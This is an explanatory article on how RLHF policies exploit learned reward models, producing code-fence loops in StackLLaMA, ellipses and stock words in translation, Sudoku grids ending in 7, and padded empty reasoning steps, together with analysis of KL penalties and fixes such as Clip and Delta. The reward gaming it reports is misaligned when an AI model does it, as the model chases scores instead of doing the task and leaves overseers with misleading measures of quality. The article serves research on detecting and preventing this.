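# Repetition loops that learned reward models encourage in RLHF

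## How reward-model training works and what counts as a repetition loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to human judgements about which of two responses is better, and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. The score only approximates what people want, so training can raise it in ways nobody intended. For example, the language model may learn to repeat the same phrase, sentence, reasoning step or list item, sometimes until it reaches the length limit, because the reward model scores the repetition highly or does not penalise it.

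Language models also get stuck in repetition without a reward model. A model that loops after RLHF may have looped before it, and working out what the reward contributed requires knowing something about where the reward comes from.

### From human comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model.

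For the second step, the language model writes two or more responses to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Engineers usually build the reward model out of a language model, adding a small layer that reads the internal state at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and turns it into a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model ties these numbers to the human choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as

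P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Equal scores mean a coin flip. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the choice the person made. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, the loss on each pair is

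L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, and only for pairs that someone compared. If annotators rarely saw a response that repeats one line two hundred times, the loss does little to constrain that response's score, but the reward model will still assign one. Lambert gives the example of rare tokens that raise the score through accidents of reward-model training, so that repeating them increases the reward.

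The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model in training, now called the policy, samples a response to a prompt (a rollout), and the reward model scores it. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from that score, such as the average score of several rollouts on the same prompt, to get the advantage. The update then makes the response's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose four rollouts score 1, 1, 1 and 3. The average is 1.5, so the last has an advantage of +1.5 and the others have −0.5 each. In standard RLHF the score covers the whole response, so if the highest-scoring response contains a loop, the update raises the probability of the loop along with whatever made the response good. Over many updates, such responses can make up a growing share of the rollouts and be rewarded more often, a process called amplification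 across updates.

Left alone, the policy would chase the score anywhere. Most implementations therefore charge it for moving away from π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the KL penalty. For a sampled response, implementations estimate it by adding up log π(token) − log π_ref(token) over the tokens, which penalises the policy for writing text that was unlikely under the earlier model. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applied the penalty at each token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses peaks and then falls. Lambert lists repeated text among its visible signs.

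The coefficient β sets the exchange rate between reward and distance. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports settings from an open study, with β = 0.05 and rollouts at temperature 0.7. (Temperature controls randomness in sampling; at zero the model always takes the most probable token, which is known as greedy decoding.) How weak a brake that can be follows from the exact solution of the objective, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes out. In the notation used here it is

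π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β).

At the optimum with β = 0.05, a one-point reward advantage multiplies the odds of one response over another by e²⁰, or roughly 485 million. Real training stops far short of that optimum. The formula also weights each response by π_ref(y), its probability under the earlier model, so a response that model often produces needs a smaller reward advantage to become likely than one it almost never produces.

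Developers now also use sources of reward other than human preferences. A process reward model scores each step of a solution separately, and the return is the sum of those scores. Verifiable rewards come from rules, such as a check of the final answer. LLM judges are language models prompted to grade the output.

### Loops, stock phrases and rep-n

A repetition loop is a span of text that repeats again and again within one response, often until the length limit. A stock phrase recurs across many responses without looping in any of them. Lambert's examples from early chat models are "Certainly!" and "As an AI language model". A reader can spot a loop in a single response but has to compare many responses to spot a stock phrase.

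The usual measure of repetition within a text is rep-n. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and a text of L tokens contains L − n + 1 of them. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, define

rep-n = 1 − (number of unique n-grams) / (L − n + 1).

If each word counts as one token, "the answer is 4 so the answer is 4" has nine tokens and seven 3-grams. "The answer is" and "answer is 4" each occur twice, so only five 3-grams are distinct, and rep-3 is 1 − 5/7, or about 0.29. A sentence of ten different words written twenty times in a row has 198 3-grams, of which ten are distinct, so its rep-3 is about 0.95.

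Rep-n measures repetition only within a single response, so a response that opens with "Certainly!" and never repeats itself scores zero, even if thousands of others open the same way. It also misses a model that restates one idea in different words each time. Ordinary prose scores above zero because names and set phrases recur, so a training run that reduces rep-n to zero has probably suppressed repetition too much. Researchers who want to count loops tend to set a threshold on rep-n, but the thresholds differ a lot between papers, which makes their loop rates hard to compare directly.

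### Looping with no reward model

Li and colleagues measured repetition in text generated by the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Its rep-2 was 47.8% before any fine-tuning. This fell to 15.1% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses with little repetition, and rose to 54.1% when the model was instead fine-tuned on a more repetitive set built from Wikipedia text. Neither fine-tuning run used a reward. Across five datasets, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, and their output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training data.

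In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues studied what happens after a sentence is repeated. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles. They then gave it 1,000 sentences from each of three sources (Wikipedia, books, and strings of randomly chosen words), with each sentence repeated 100 times, and compared each token's probability in the repeats with its probability in the first occurrence. After a single repetition, more than 90% of token probabilities had risen in all three sources. With further repetitions, they almost always kept rising until they levelled off near a ceiling. This self-reinforcement effect held even for the random words, though probabilities rose faster and higher for sentences that were more likely to begin with.

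The authors suggest that the model learns a shortcut of copying earlier text. If "I love oranges" has already appeared, the model copies "oranges" after the next "I love". Greedy decoding is very prone to this because it produces high-probability sentences, which reinforce themselves most, and has no randomness to break the loop. With greedy decoding, 44.2% of the 4-grams in the same model's continuations were duplicates, compared with 1.1% in human text. Nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens, reduced this to 1.4%.

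That was a small model by today's standards, and chat models have since improved. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent chat models largely do without anti-repetition measures, even under greedy decoding. Open reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering, still needed temperatures of at least 0.5 to 0.7 to avoid loops, and even frontier models sometimes looped in deployed products.

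In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if some 30-gram appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, the small OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger teacher model whose solutions it was trained to imitate, looped in 4%. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so the researchers attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

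They built a toy problem to show how such an error could work. A model must walk through a graph to a goal, and at one junction it faces five branches it can't tell apart. In its training examples, the walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The model can't pick out the right branch, so it spreads the 0.7 evenly over all five, giving each 0.14. Jumping back is easy to learn and keeps its 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore jumps back every time, although the examples mostly moved forward. In mathematics, the equivalent would be restating a known fact because the next real step is hard to find.

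Higher temperature removed most loops in the real models but left the students' responses much longer than the teacher's. In a further toy experiment, Pipis and colleagues made one training example in a thousand a pure loop. These examples were too rare to noticeably change how the model began its walks, but once a walk had started looping, the probability of continuing rose towards 1. If anything similar holds for large models, a small number of rewarded loops would be enough to make later loops more likely to continue.

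*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes loops of digits from loops of whole statements. Its test, LoopBench, has 700 problems chosen to provoke looping, such as long division and logical paradoxes, so models loop far more often on it than in ordinary use.

| Model | Kind | Digit loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-base | no instruction tuning | 20.6% | 1.7% |
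| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | reasoning, by imitation | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | closed, 2025 | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Digit loops occur in every kind of model, while statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models. The highest rate of statement loops in the table comes from a model trained to imitate a teacher's solutions, so a high rate isn't by itself evidence that a reward caused the loops. Duan and colleagues also found that the meaning starts to repeat before the wording does. The model's internal states already cycle through the same few clusters while its sentences still differ, so rep-n would detect such a loop late.

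In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) study why a model can't get out of a loop. They repeated the 2022 measurement on eleven open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, with up to 200 repetitions, and found the same rise. They then worked out its effect under common sampling settings. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 90%, and discards the rest. Once the loop's next token reaches that threshold alone, every other token is discarded and the chance of escape at that position is exactly zero. The loop has locked when this holds at every position in the repeated span. Half of the sentences reached that state after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the test spans were locked through the last ten repetitions. None were locked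 with pure sampling, which discards no tokens.

Sampling can make it possible to escape a loop without making it likely. At temperature 0.6 with no tokens discarded, Qwen3-4B still looped to the length limit in 53 of 360 structured-output generations, compared with 59 under its recommended settings.

These curves also imply that the KL penalty does very little to discourage repetition deep inside a loop. The penalty for a token can't exceed −log π_ref(token), which is tiny if the reference model was already nearly certain of that token. After 200 repetitions, the median token in the least loop-prone of Chen and Wang's models had log-odds of about 6, a probability of 99.75%. The penalty for that token is at most 0.0025, before multiplying by β. At β = 0.05, a thousand more tokens at that probability would reduce the reward by at most about 0.12 points. The penalty is larger for less predictable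 tokens and for entering the loop.

### Attributing a loop to the reward

When a loop appears during RLHF, the reward may have favoured repetition, failed to penalise it, or had no effect on it.

The most direct evidence that a reward favoured repetition comes from scoring a looping response with and without its repeats. If the looping version scores higher, the reward gave the policy an incentive to loop. If the two score the same, the reward only failed to penalise the loop. The advantage then carries no information about repetition, so any looping the policy started with can persist, or spread because it occurs in responses that score well for other reasons.

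To show that the reward played no part in a model's looping, one needs the loop rate from before reinforcement learning. Pipis and colleagues compared Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the same model after a light round of reinforcement learning. The two looped about equally often, so in that case the looping began before reinforcement learning. Such comparisons must use the same temperature and truncation settings, because switching from pure sampling to top-p 0.9 can trap a model in a loop even if the model itself is unchanged.

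## Repeated code fences and ellipses in models trained on human ratings

On 5 April 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, published *StackLLaMA*, a guide to every step of RLHF on Meta's LLaMA. Beeching, Belkada and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter version to answer questions from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow for programming. Some of their runs failed. The reward suddenly jumped, but the answers were mostly code fences, the rows of three backticks that open and close a block of code.

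### Why a code fence scored well

Stack Exchange readers vote on answers, so an engineer can tell which of two answers people preferred without paying anyone to compare them. Hugging Face's dataset card for *StackExchange Paired* describes converting the web pages from HTML to Markdown, pairing a better-rated answer with a worse-rated one, and keeping at most ten pairs per question. Markdown is a plain-text format that puts a code sample between two fences, so after the conversion a model could detect code in an answer from a single short string, the fence.

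The reward model was also a LLaMA model and learned from the pairwise loss described earlier. According to Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, the team trained it for one pass over 100,000 pairs and held back 50,000 for evaluation. They then ran PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. To save memory, they froze LLaMA's own weights and trained only small added layers, so the policy and the reference model for the KL penalty shared one base. At each step, they sampled answers, scored each one together with its question, and updated the added layers.

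Beeching and colleagues attribute the fences to the votes, in which answers with code blocks usually ranked higher than answers without them. Suppose, for illustration, that the answer with code wins 73% of the pairs in which only one answer has code. A reward model that used only the presence of fences would minimize its loss on those pairs by scoring the answer with fences about one point higher. That score reflects the votes fairly, since people who ask programming questions tend to want code, and the code comes in fences. However, the policy can get the extra point by printing fences with no code in them.

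This explains the first fence better than the hundredth. Real answers contain only a handful of fences, so the votes provide almost no information about an answer with two hundred. The reward model may have increased the reward for every additional fence. Or it may have increased the reward once, for looking like a code answer, and added nothing for later fences, in which case the self-reinforcement effect could have kept the loop going. Either would produce a jump in reward along with pages of backticks. Scoring the same answer with two fences and again with two hundred would distinguish between them.

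The held-out pairs were unlikely to reveal that a reward model was using code fences as a shortcut. They came from the same sites and voters as the training pairs, so the shortcut would improve the model's predictions on them too. Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting by noting that an over-optimised model still scores well on held-out data, while an overfitted one does badly.

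The team says it saw the problem "fairly rarely" but gives no count of runs, and it says the released model came out of many experiments and failed runs. This short engineering note is good evidence that an answer full of code fences can get a high score, because the team saw both directly. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because nobody changed the votes to see whether the fences went away.

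Lambert's *Lecture 9* gives a second example. A slide on what over-optimised early chat models sound like shows stock phrases, hedging, and an output that repeats the word "Javascript", separated by commas. Lambert doesn't name the model or the reward that produced it, and nothing in the example shows that it had the same cause as the repeated code fences. The two reports may not be independent, because Hugging Face's *Llama-se-rm-peft*, the card for the StackLLaMA reward model, lists Lambert among the guide's seven authors.

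### Sudokus that end in 7

Unlike the StackLLaMA team, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) could compare the learned reward with true quality, because they made the ratings themselves in part of *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. In their Sudoku task, the model receives the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid, row by row, and writes the rest. The reward is the probability that the finished grid is valid, as estimated by a classifier trained on labelled grids. A few lines of code can check a Sudoku, so the researchers always knew whether a grid was valid.

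In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid. They deliberately mislabelled 500 invalid grids as valid, which was 0.05% of the data. These 500 were the only grids that ended in 7. The classifier was right on 99.3% of held-out examples, but it classified all 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7 as valid.

A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid completed 74.7% of puzzles correctly. Reinforcement learning against the classifier made it far worse. Fewer than 15% of its grids were valid at any point in this training, even though the average reward rose above 0.8, which should have meant that more than 80% were valid. About 85% of the grids ended in 7.

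So few bad labels mattered so much because successive updates amplified their effect. Only one in a thousand of the grids labelled valid ended in 7, so a model that imitated them would write that ending about as often. But a rollout that happens to end in 7 scores close to 1 even when the grid is wrong, so the ending becomes more common from batch to batch. Writing a final 7 is also far easier to learn than solving the grid, because it takes one token, while a real solution takes as many as 45 correct ones.

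The 85% figure does not indicate how often this happens elsewhere. The Sudoku-writing model had 43,000 parameters, and Pang and colleagues chose the KL coefficient that gave the highest reward on validation puzzles because they wanted to show that such gaming exists. They leave open how easily it arises in practice. Their experiment adds a causal link to the StackLLaMA account. They knew which labels were wrong and what pattern those labels shared, and that pattern came to dominate the output.

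### Ellipses in translation

The same paper also describes a case in which nobody planted anything. The model translated Chinese into English, and its reward came from professional ratings. Experts had marked up to five of the most serious error spans in each translation. A scorer trained on those marks predicted whether each token lay outside an error, and the translation model received that prediction as the token's reward.

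The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of error. During training, the reward for an ellipsis stayed close to one, and the share of sampled translations containing one rose above three quarters. Retraining lowered the translation model's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, from 23.1 to at most 21.0 across several runs.

The experts were probably right about the ellipses they saw, which were used appropriately. But their ratings provide almost no evidence about whether a translation needs another ellipsis. Pang and colleagues call this a naturally occurring spurious correlation, meaning that a feature goes with good ratings in the data without being a reason for them. The code fences in StackLLaMA fit that description, although the code inside them often is a reason to prefer an answer.

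In other runs, the translation model overused other words. One was "conduct", which made up 0.01% of the tokens in the ratings and which experts had marked correct about 95% of the time. The model began to write that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" of the Zika virus, where the human translation said they had reported it. In another run, the phrase "in accordance with" kept appearing. The researchers suspect that if such tokens were banned, the model would learn to overuse others, perhaps less obvious ones. Their results don't test that, but the variation from run to run makes it plausible.

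In the terms used so far, these are stock phrases. The measurement counts translations with at least one ellipsis, and a translation with exactly one contains no loop. The same is true of grids ending in 7. These results and runs of code fences have the same cause, an easily produced token that raters happened to favour. Whether such a token spreads across many outputs or repeats within one depends on other factors, including how the reward changes with the second and third copy.

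### A reward that marked repetition down

Another of the Sudoku experiments suggests that a reward may be unsafe even if it penalises repetition. This time the classifier was trained on correctly labelled data, with 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 invalid ones drawn at random. A valid grid never repeats a number in its last row, but 99.9% of the invalid examples had repeats among those last nine numbers, so a classifier could do extremely well by checking only for these repeats. The trained classifier reached 99.9% accuracy on held-out data.

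Pang and colleagues then sorted what the policy wrote over the first 1,500 training steps.

| Last nine numbers | Grid | Outputs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| contain a repeat | invalid | 13,053 | 0.670 |
| no repeat | invalid | 123,645 | 0.983 |
| no repeat | valid | 9,638 | 0.999 |

The policy learned to avoid repeats, and more than nine in ten outputs had none. Of these, 92.8% were wrong. The average rewards suggest this happened because the policy gained little from being correct. Going from a repeating grid to a non-repeating but invalid one raised the reward by 0.31, while going from there to a correct grid added only 0.016.

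The classifier gave the policy's repeating grids an average score of 0.670, even though it must have rejected nearly every grid with a repeat in its own test data to reach 99.9% accuracy. The policy's mistakes evidently didn't look like the random mistakes the classifier had learned from, and its detection of repeats, the one feature it had learned well, became unreliable on them.

The result shows that the absence of repetition, like a code fence, can become an easy substitute for quality. Its numbers can't be assumed to apply to a paragraph that loops to the length limit, because that is very different from a repeated digit in a row of nine.

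### Repetition that the ratings never covered

The third cause that Pang and colleagues study does not require a misleading correlation. As the policy changes during training, it may begin to write text unlike anything in the reward model's data. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change while the rule that scores them stays the same.

In the Sudoku version, every grid in the classifier's data, valid or invalid, ended in 1. The classifier passed one of 1,000 invalid test grids that also ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in other digits. Under reinforcement learning, the reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of the grids were valid.

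With real text, which way the policy drifts depends on what the reward model's training data left out. One experiment trained a model to summarise groups of news articles, using a classifier's estimate of whether each summary was faithful to every article in the group as the reward. No summary in the classifier's training data was shorter than seven tokens. After training, over 90% of the model's summaries had two tokens or fewer. A nearly empty summary doesn't contradict the articles, so the classifier wasn't strictly wrong, but these summaries didn't do the intended task.

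The other experiment moved towards repetition. It is the one case in the paper of text repeating within a single output. The model translated German into English, and the reward was BLEURT, a learned metric fitted to experts' ratings of translations. Those ratings covered 247,157 translations, of which just 58 were so repetitive that over 40% of their 3-grams had occurred before. Hardly any were long either: 0.01% ran past 180 tokens. So the metric had seen almost no long translations and almost no repetitive ones. (The paper's count is close to rep-3 but may run higher. Its appendix works out a short example at 40% that rep-3 would put at 25%.)

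Training succeeded by the usual measure, raising BLEURT on the test set from 63.9 to 65.5. But as the score rose, the model's translations of source sentences longer than 180 tokens became more repetitive. In human translations of such sentences, about 12% of 3-grams were repeated, and the model's rate rose well above that. One translation printed in the paper begins by discussing adopted children in fiction and ends by repeating "and then, you know".

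During the first 45,000 training steps, BLEURT effectively did not penalize repetition. Translations with over 40% repetition had an average score of 42.7, while those with under 20% averaged 42.3.

Pang and colleagues conclude that the reward did not discourage repetition and that the model therefore exploited it. The averages support the first claim but do not fully support the second. Exploitation requires repetition to raise the reward, and a difference of 0.4 points between two groups of different sentences is weak evidence that it did. The comparison could also hide a larger gain. If the model mostly repeated itself on hard sentences, those translations would have scored low anyway, and the repetition might have been raising their scores. Comparing repetitive and plain translations of the same sentence would show whether it was. The translator may also have already tended towards repetition,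 as models often do without any reward, and a reward that neither favoured nor penalised repetition may have let that tendency grow.

The fence loop probably combined the two causes. Code fences correlated with preferred answers in the votes, so printing one raised the reward, and the votes covered nothing like an answer made entirely of fences. A reward model trained on even a few such answers, each paired with a normal one that people preferred, would have been somewhat more likely to score them low.

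### What the KL penalty charges for a loop

Beeching and colleagues were not very worried, because they thought the KL penalty should generally counteract such exploits. In the lecture, Lambert also calls the penalty the main tool in practice. But the StackLLaMA procedure already included a KL penalty, so it was presumably active when the repeated code fences appeared. Chen and Wang's measurements implied that the penalty is almost zero deep inside a loop, so any protection has to come mostly from the penalty for entering it.

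This example uses a policy that has learned to print code fences where the original model would have written prose. The probabilities below are invented, but they follow the pattern of the self-reinforcement effect. The penalties are in nats (the unit of natural logarithms), before multiplying by β.

| Token | Original model | Policy | Charge (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| first fence | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 9.10 |
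| second fence | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.56 |
| third fence | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| each later fence | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The last line is ln(0.99 / 0.95), or about 0.041. The three tokens that start the loop incur a total penalty of 11.2 nats, and about 270 further fences at 0.041 each would add the same amount. In practice it would take more, because the original model's probability for the next repeat would keep rising past 0.95.

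With β = 0.05, the penalty subtracts 0.56 points of reward for entering the loop and 0.002 for each later fence. If the reward model gives a full point for looking like an answer with code, that is almost twice the penalty for entering. After that, a gain of even a hundredth of a point per fence exceeds the penalty, so printing fences up to the length limit increases the total reward. If further fences add no reward, the penalty favours stopping, but by so little that ordinary noise in the scores could outweigh it.

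So the penalty applies mainly when the model enters a loop, and its size in points depends on β. Pang and colleagues mention that Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant used a β of 0.001. At that setting, entering the same loop would lower the reward by about a hundredth of a point. But β values from different projects aren't directly comparable, because the same β restrains a model much less when rewards range from 0 to 100 than when they range from 0 to 1.

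The KL penalty is zero at the start of training, because the policy and the original model are identical and log π − log π_ref is zero for every token, however unlikely. A rollout that contains a fence loop at this stage therefore keeps its whole reward. The penalty appears only as updates make the loop more likely than it was under the original model. If the original model almost never starts such a loop, many runs will never sample one early enough for it to become common, which may be part of why the StackLLaMA team rarely saw the problem.

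By this arithmetic, the team's view is right for a loop that the original model rarely enters and the reward slightly favours. Pang and colleagues' experiments show that it fails outside those limits, since all their reinforcement learning runs included a KL penalty. For the grids ending in 7, raising the probability of the final digit from 0.001 to 0.85 adds ln(850), or 6.7 nats, to the KL term once per grid. They tried KL coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1, so the penalty for the trick was between 0.07 and 0.67 points, while the reward could rise from near 0 to near 1 on a puzzle the model would otherwise have got wrong.

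The ellipses spread at a KL coefficient of 0.1. In that setup, each token receives its own reward and the return is their sum, so an extra token that scores close to one adds nearly a whole point. If training raised the chance of an ellipsis at some position from one in a thousand (a guess) to one in two, the penalty would be 6.2 nats, or 0.62 points, and adding the ellipsis would still increase the total. In the German translations, the researchers reported that repetition remained a problem "even for large β". This would be expected if the original translation model already tended to repeat, because the penalty keeps the policy close to that model.

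Researchers disagree about whether a larger KL penalty coefficient, β, improves the text or only slows training. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance from the original model, though training may need more steps to reach that distance. Pang and colleagues cite 2022 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained policies against smaller copies of it. By Pang and colleagues' account, a larger β changed how quickly training reached a given distance but did not improve the true score there. If that holds generally, raising β has about the same effect as stopping training early, which can still rescue a run if somebody knows when to stop.

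The penalty weight β is hard to choose because the reward can't be used as the guide. A developer who picks β by the highest reward will let the exploit through, as Pang and colleagues did on purpose, so the developer needs some other measure of quality. Pang and colleagues also point out that the penalty applies to one response at a time. This matters for stock phrases because the penalty can't express a condition on the whole set of responses, such as that no more than one translation in fifty should contain an ellipsis.

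Their other suggestions concern the reward or the data. One is to train a second model to distinguish the policy's outputs from human-written text, and to train the policy to produce text that the second model can't distinguish. This model would easily detect a page of fences, but this kind of adversarial training is hard to get working for text. The remedy they consider most effective so far is to keep collecting human ratings of the policy's latest outputs, so that outputs exploiting the reward model get low ratings, which are then used to train the next one. This takes money and time at every round, and for translation it requires people who read both languages. The StackLLaMA team had chosen Stack Exchange votes to avoid this kind of expense, but the voters had never seen an answer made of backticks.

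## Repeated reasoning steps in mathematics training

The reward model in the StackLLaMA runs gave each answer a single score. When training instead sums the scores that a process reward model gives to each step, each extra step can increase the total reward. In October 2024, Gao, Xu and colleagues showed in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that a policy can learn to exploit this by writing steps with no content.

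They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on mathematics questions with known answers, and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. For a solution with K steps, and leaving out the KL penalty, the return was

return = α · (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) + w · C.

Here r_k is the process reward model's score for step k, between 0 and 1. C is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. The weights were α = 1 for the step scores and w = 5 for a correct answer.

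### A return of 146.42

In one sample from this training, the model answers a question about the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. Its first five steps are "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". None of these steps contains any mathematics, but the reward model scored each one between 0.93 and 0.98. Together they earned 4.78 points, almost as much as a correct answer.

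The solution then continued with steps of a single word or symbol. Near the end, a symbol scored 0.20, "Step ready" scored 0.12 and "Step nothing" scored 0.13. The sample's total return was 146.42. No step can score above 1, so the sample must have had at least 142 steps, even if the final answer was right and added 5 points.

With these weights, a correct answer earns 5, as much as 25 filler steps scored 0.20 each or about 42 scored 0.12 each. The full return is worth about 29 correct answers.

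Gao and colleagues list the weights in their general training settings. They refer to those settings when describing this run but do not repeat the numbers beside the sample, so the weights very probably apply to it. Their formula for the objective includes no weight for the correctness reward. If that weight were 1, five filler steps at 0.20 each would earn as much reward as a correct answer, which would make the problem worse.

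Although a policy could in principle solve the problem and then add filler, the 5 points for a correct answer have little influence on what it learns when returns vary by a hundred points with the number of steps. Suppose one rollout solves the question in six steps scored 0.9 each, for a return of 10.4, while another gets it wrong and collects 146 points from filler. The update strongly favours the second rollout.

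The KL penalty did not prevent this either. Its coefficient was 0.1, so a step scored 0.12 still increases the total reward if the KL summed over its tokens is below 1.2 nats. After a page of similar steps, the self-reinforcement effect makes this condition easy to meet.

In another run from the same paper, the learned reward scored each solution only once, after it was finished. Response length and accuracy stayed close to those from training with the correctness reward alone. This suggests that the problem came from rewarding every step rather than from simply adding a learned reward.

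### Why an empty step scores above zero

Gao and colleagues automatically labelled the solution steps that the reward model learned from. They used a larger model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, to generate 16 solutions to each training question, and then to continue each solution eight times from the end of every step. A step counted as correct if any of its eight continuations reached the right answer.

This is a lenient test. If the larger model succeeds from a given point only one time in five, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. The test also doesn't measure whether a step is useful. "Understand pattern" doesn't advance the solution, but it doesn't stop the larger model from solving the problem afterwards, so it will usually pass on any question that model can solve. A score of 0.98 for such a step may accurately predict its label.

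Read as probabilities, the scores of 0.12 and 0.13 mean that "Step ready" and "Step nothing" are probably wrong, and a rule that rejected every step below 0.5 would have rejected both. The reward model therefore did give the emptiest steps in this sample poor scores, although Gao and colleagues conclude that it can't effectively classify meaningless repetition as poor. These steps still added a little to the total reward because the step scores were summed and the lowest possible score is zero, which is also what a policy gets when it stops writing.

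So there were two separate faults. The reward model overrated generic steps, and the return paid for bad ones.

### Why length penalties can fail

Gao and colleagues then measured the incentive directly by scoring a solution with and without added repetition. Their printed example is a word problem about sharing out 220 baseball cards. One altered solution adds empty steps such as "Step done" and "Step end" after the working, another repeats a middle step, and a third repeats the last sentence, "The answer is: 110". Under the raw step rewards, adding empty steps or repeating the middle step raised the return far above that of the original solution.

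A length penalty, an obvious remedy, also gave very high returns to the empty steps and the repeated middle step in their comparison. It favoured the repeated last sentence too when there were enough copies.

A penalty of c per step stops only steps that score below c. With c = 0.1, "Step ready" still earns a net reward of 0.02, and a repeated middle step scored 0.90 earns 0.80. Raising c to 0.5 would make the net reward for "Step ready" negative, but the repeated middle step would still earn 0.40. It would also discourage any difficult but necessary step that the reward model scored below 0.5. Because the penalty is the same for repeated and necessary steps, no single value of c separates them.

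Gao and colleagues describe the penalty as constant for each step, but their formula multiplies c by the step's number, so later steps receive larger penalties. This eventually stops repetition, but with c = 0.01, each copy of a step scored 0.90 would still increase the total reward until about step 90.

Length normalisation divides each step score by the number of steps, so the return is the average step score. Empty steps lower the return because they score below the average, but copies of a high-scoring step raise it. For example, if a solution's three steps score 0.98, 0.70 and 0.60, the average is 0.76, and five more copies of the first step raise it to 0.90. In the synthetic test, enough copies of the last sentence made the altered solution score higher than the original under this method too.

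Normalisation is still much safer than the raw sum. The average can't exceed 1, so with a weight of 5 on correctness, padding can't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. A padded solution can score higher than a concise one only when both are right or both are wrong.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two changes to the step rewards. Clip chooses a threshold η and replaces each score with

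min(r_k − η, 0).

A step that scores above the threshold gets zero reward, and a step that scores below it gets a negative reward equal to the difference between its score and the threshold. Since no step gets a positive reward, adding steps can't increase the total reward.

Delta replaces each score with the difference between it and the next one. The last step's score drops out, because the correctness reward already covers the final answer:

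- r_k − r_{k+1} for every step before the second-to-last
- r_{K−1} for the second-to-last step
- 0 for the last step.

Added together, these give

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r_{K−2} − r_{K−1}) + r_{K−1} = r₁.

Every score except the first is added once and subtracted once, so the sum reduces to r₁. It can't exceed 1, however many steps the solution has.

The table applies both methods to an invented solution. Without padding, the solution has only the steps "Set up the equation", "Solve for x" and "State the answer".

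| Step | Score | Clip (η = 0.7) | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the equation | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Solve for x | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solve for x (copy) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solve for x (copy) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| "Step ready" | 0.12 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| "Step ready" | 0.12 | −0.58 | 0.12 | −0.58 |
| State the answer | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4.79 | −1.16 | 0.95 | 0 |

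The unpadded solution has a raw total of 2.75, so padding adds 2.04 points. Under Clip, padding lowers the total from 0 to −1.16. Under Delta, the total is 0.95 with or without padding.

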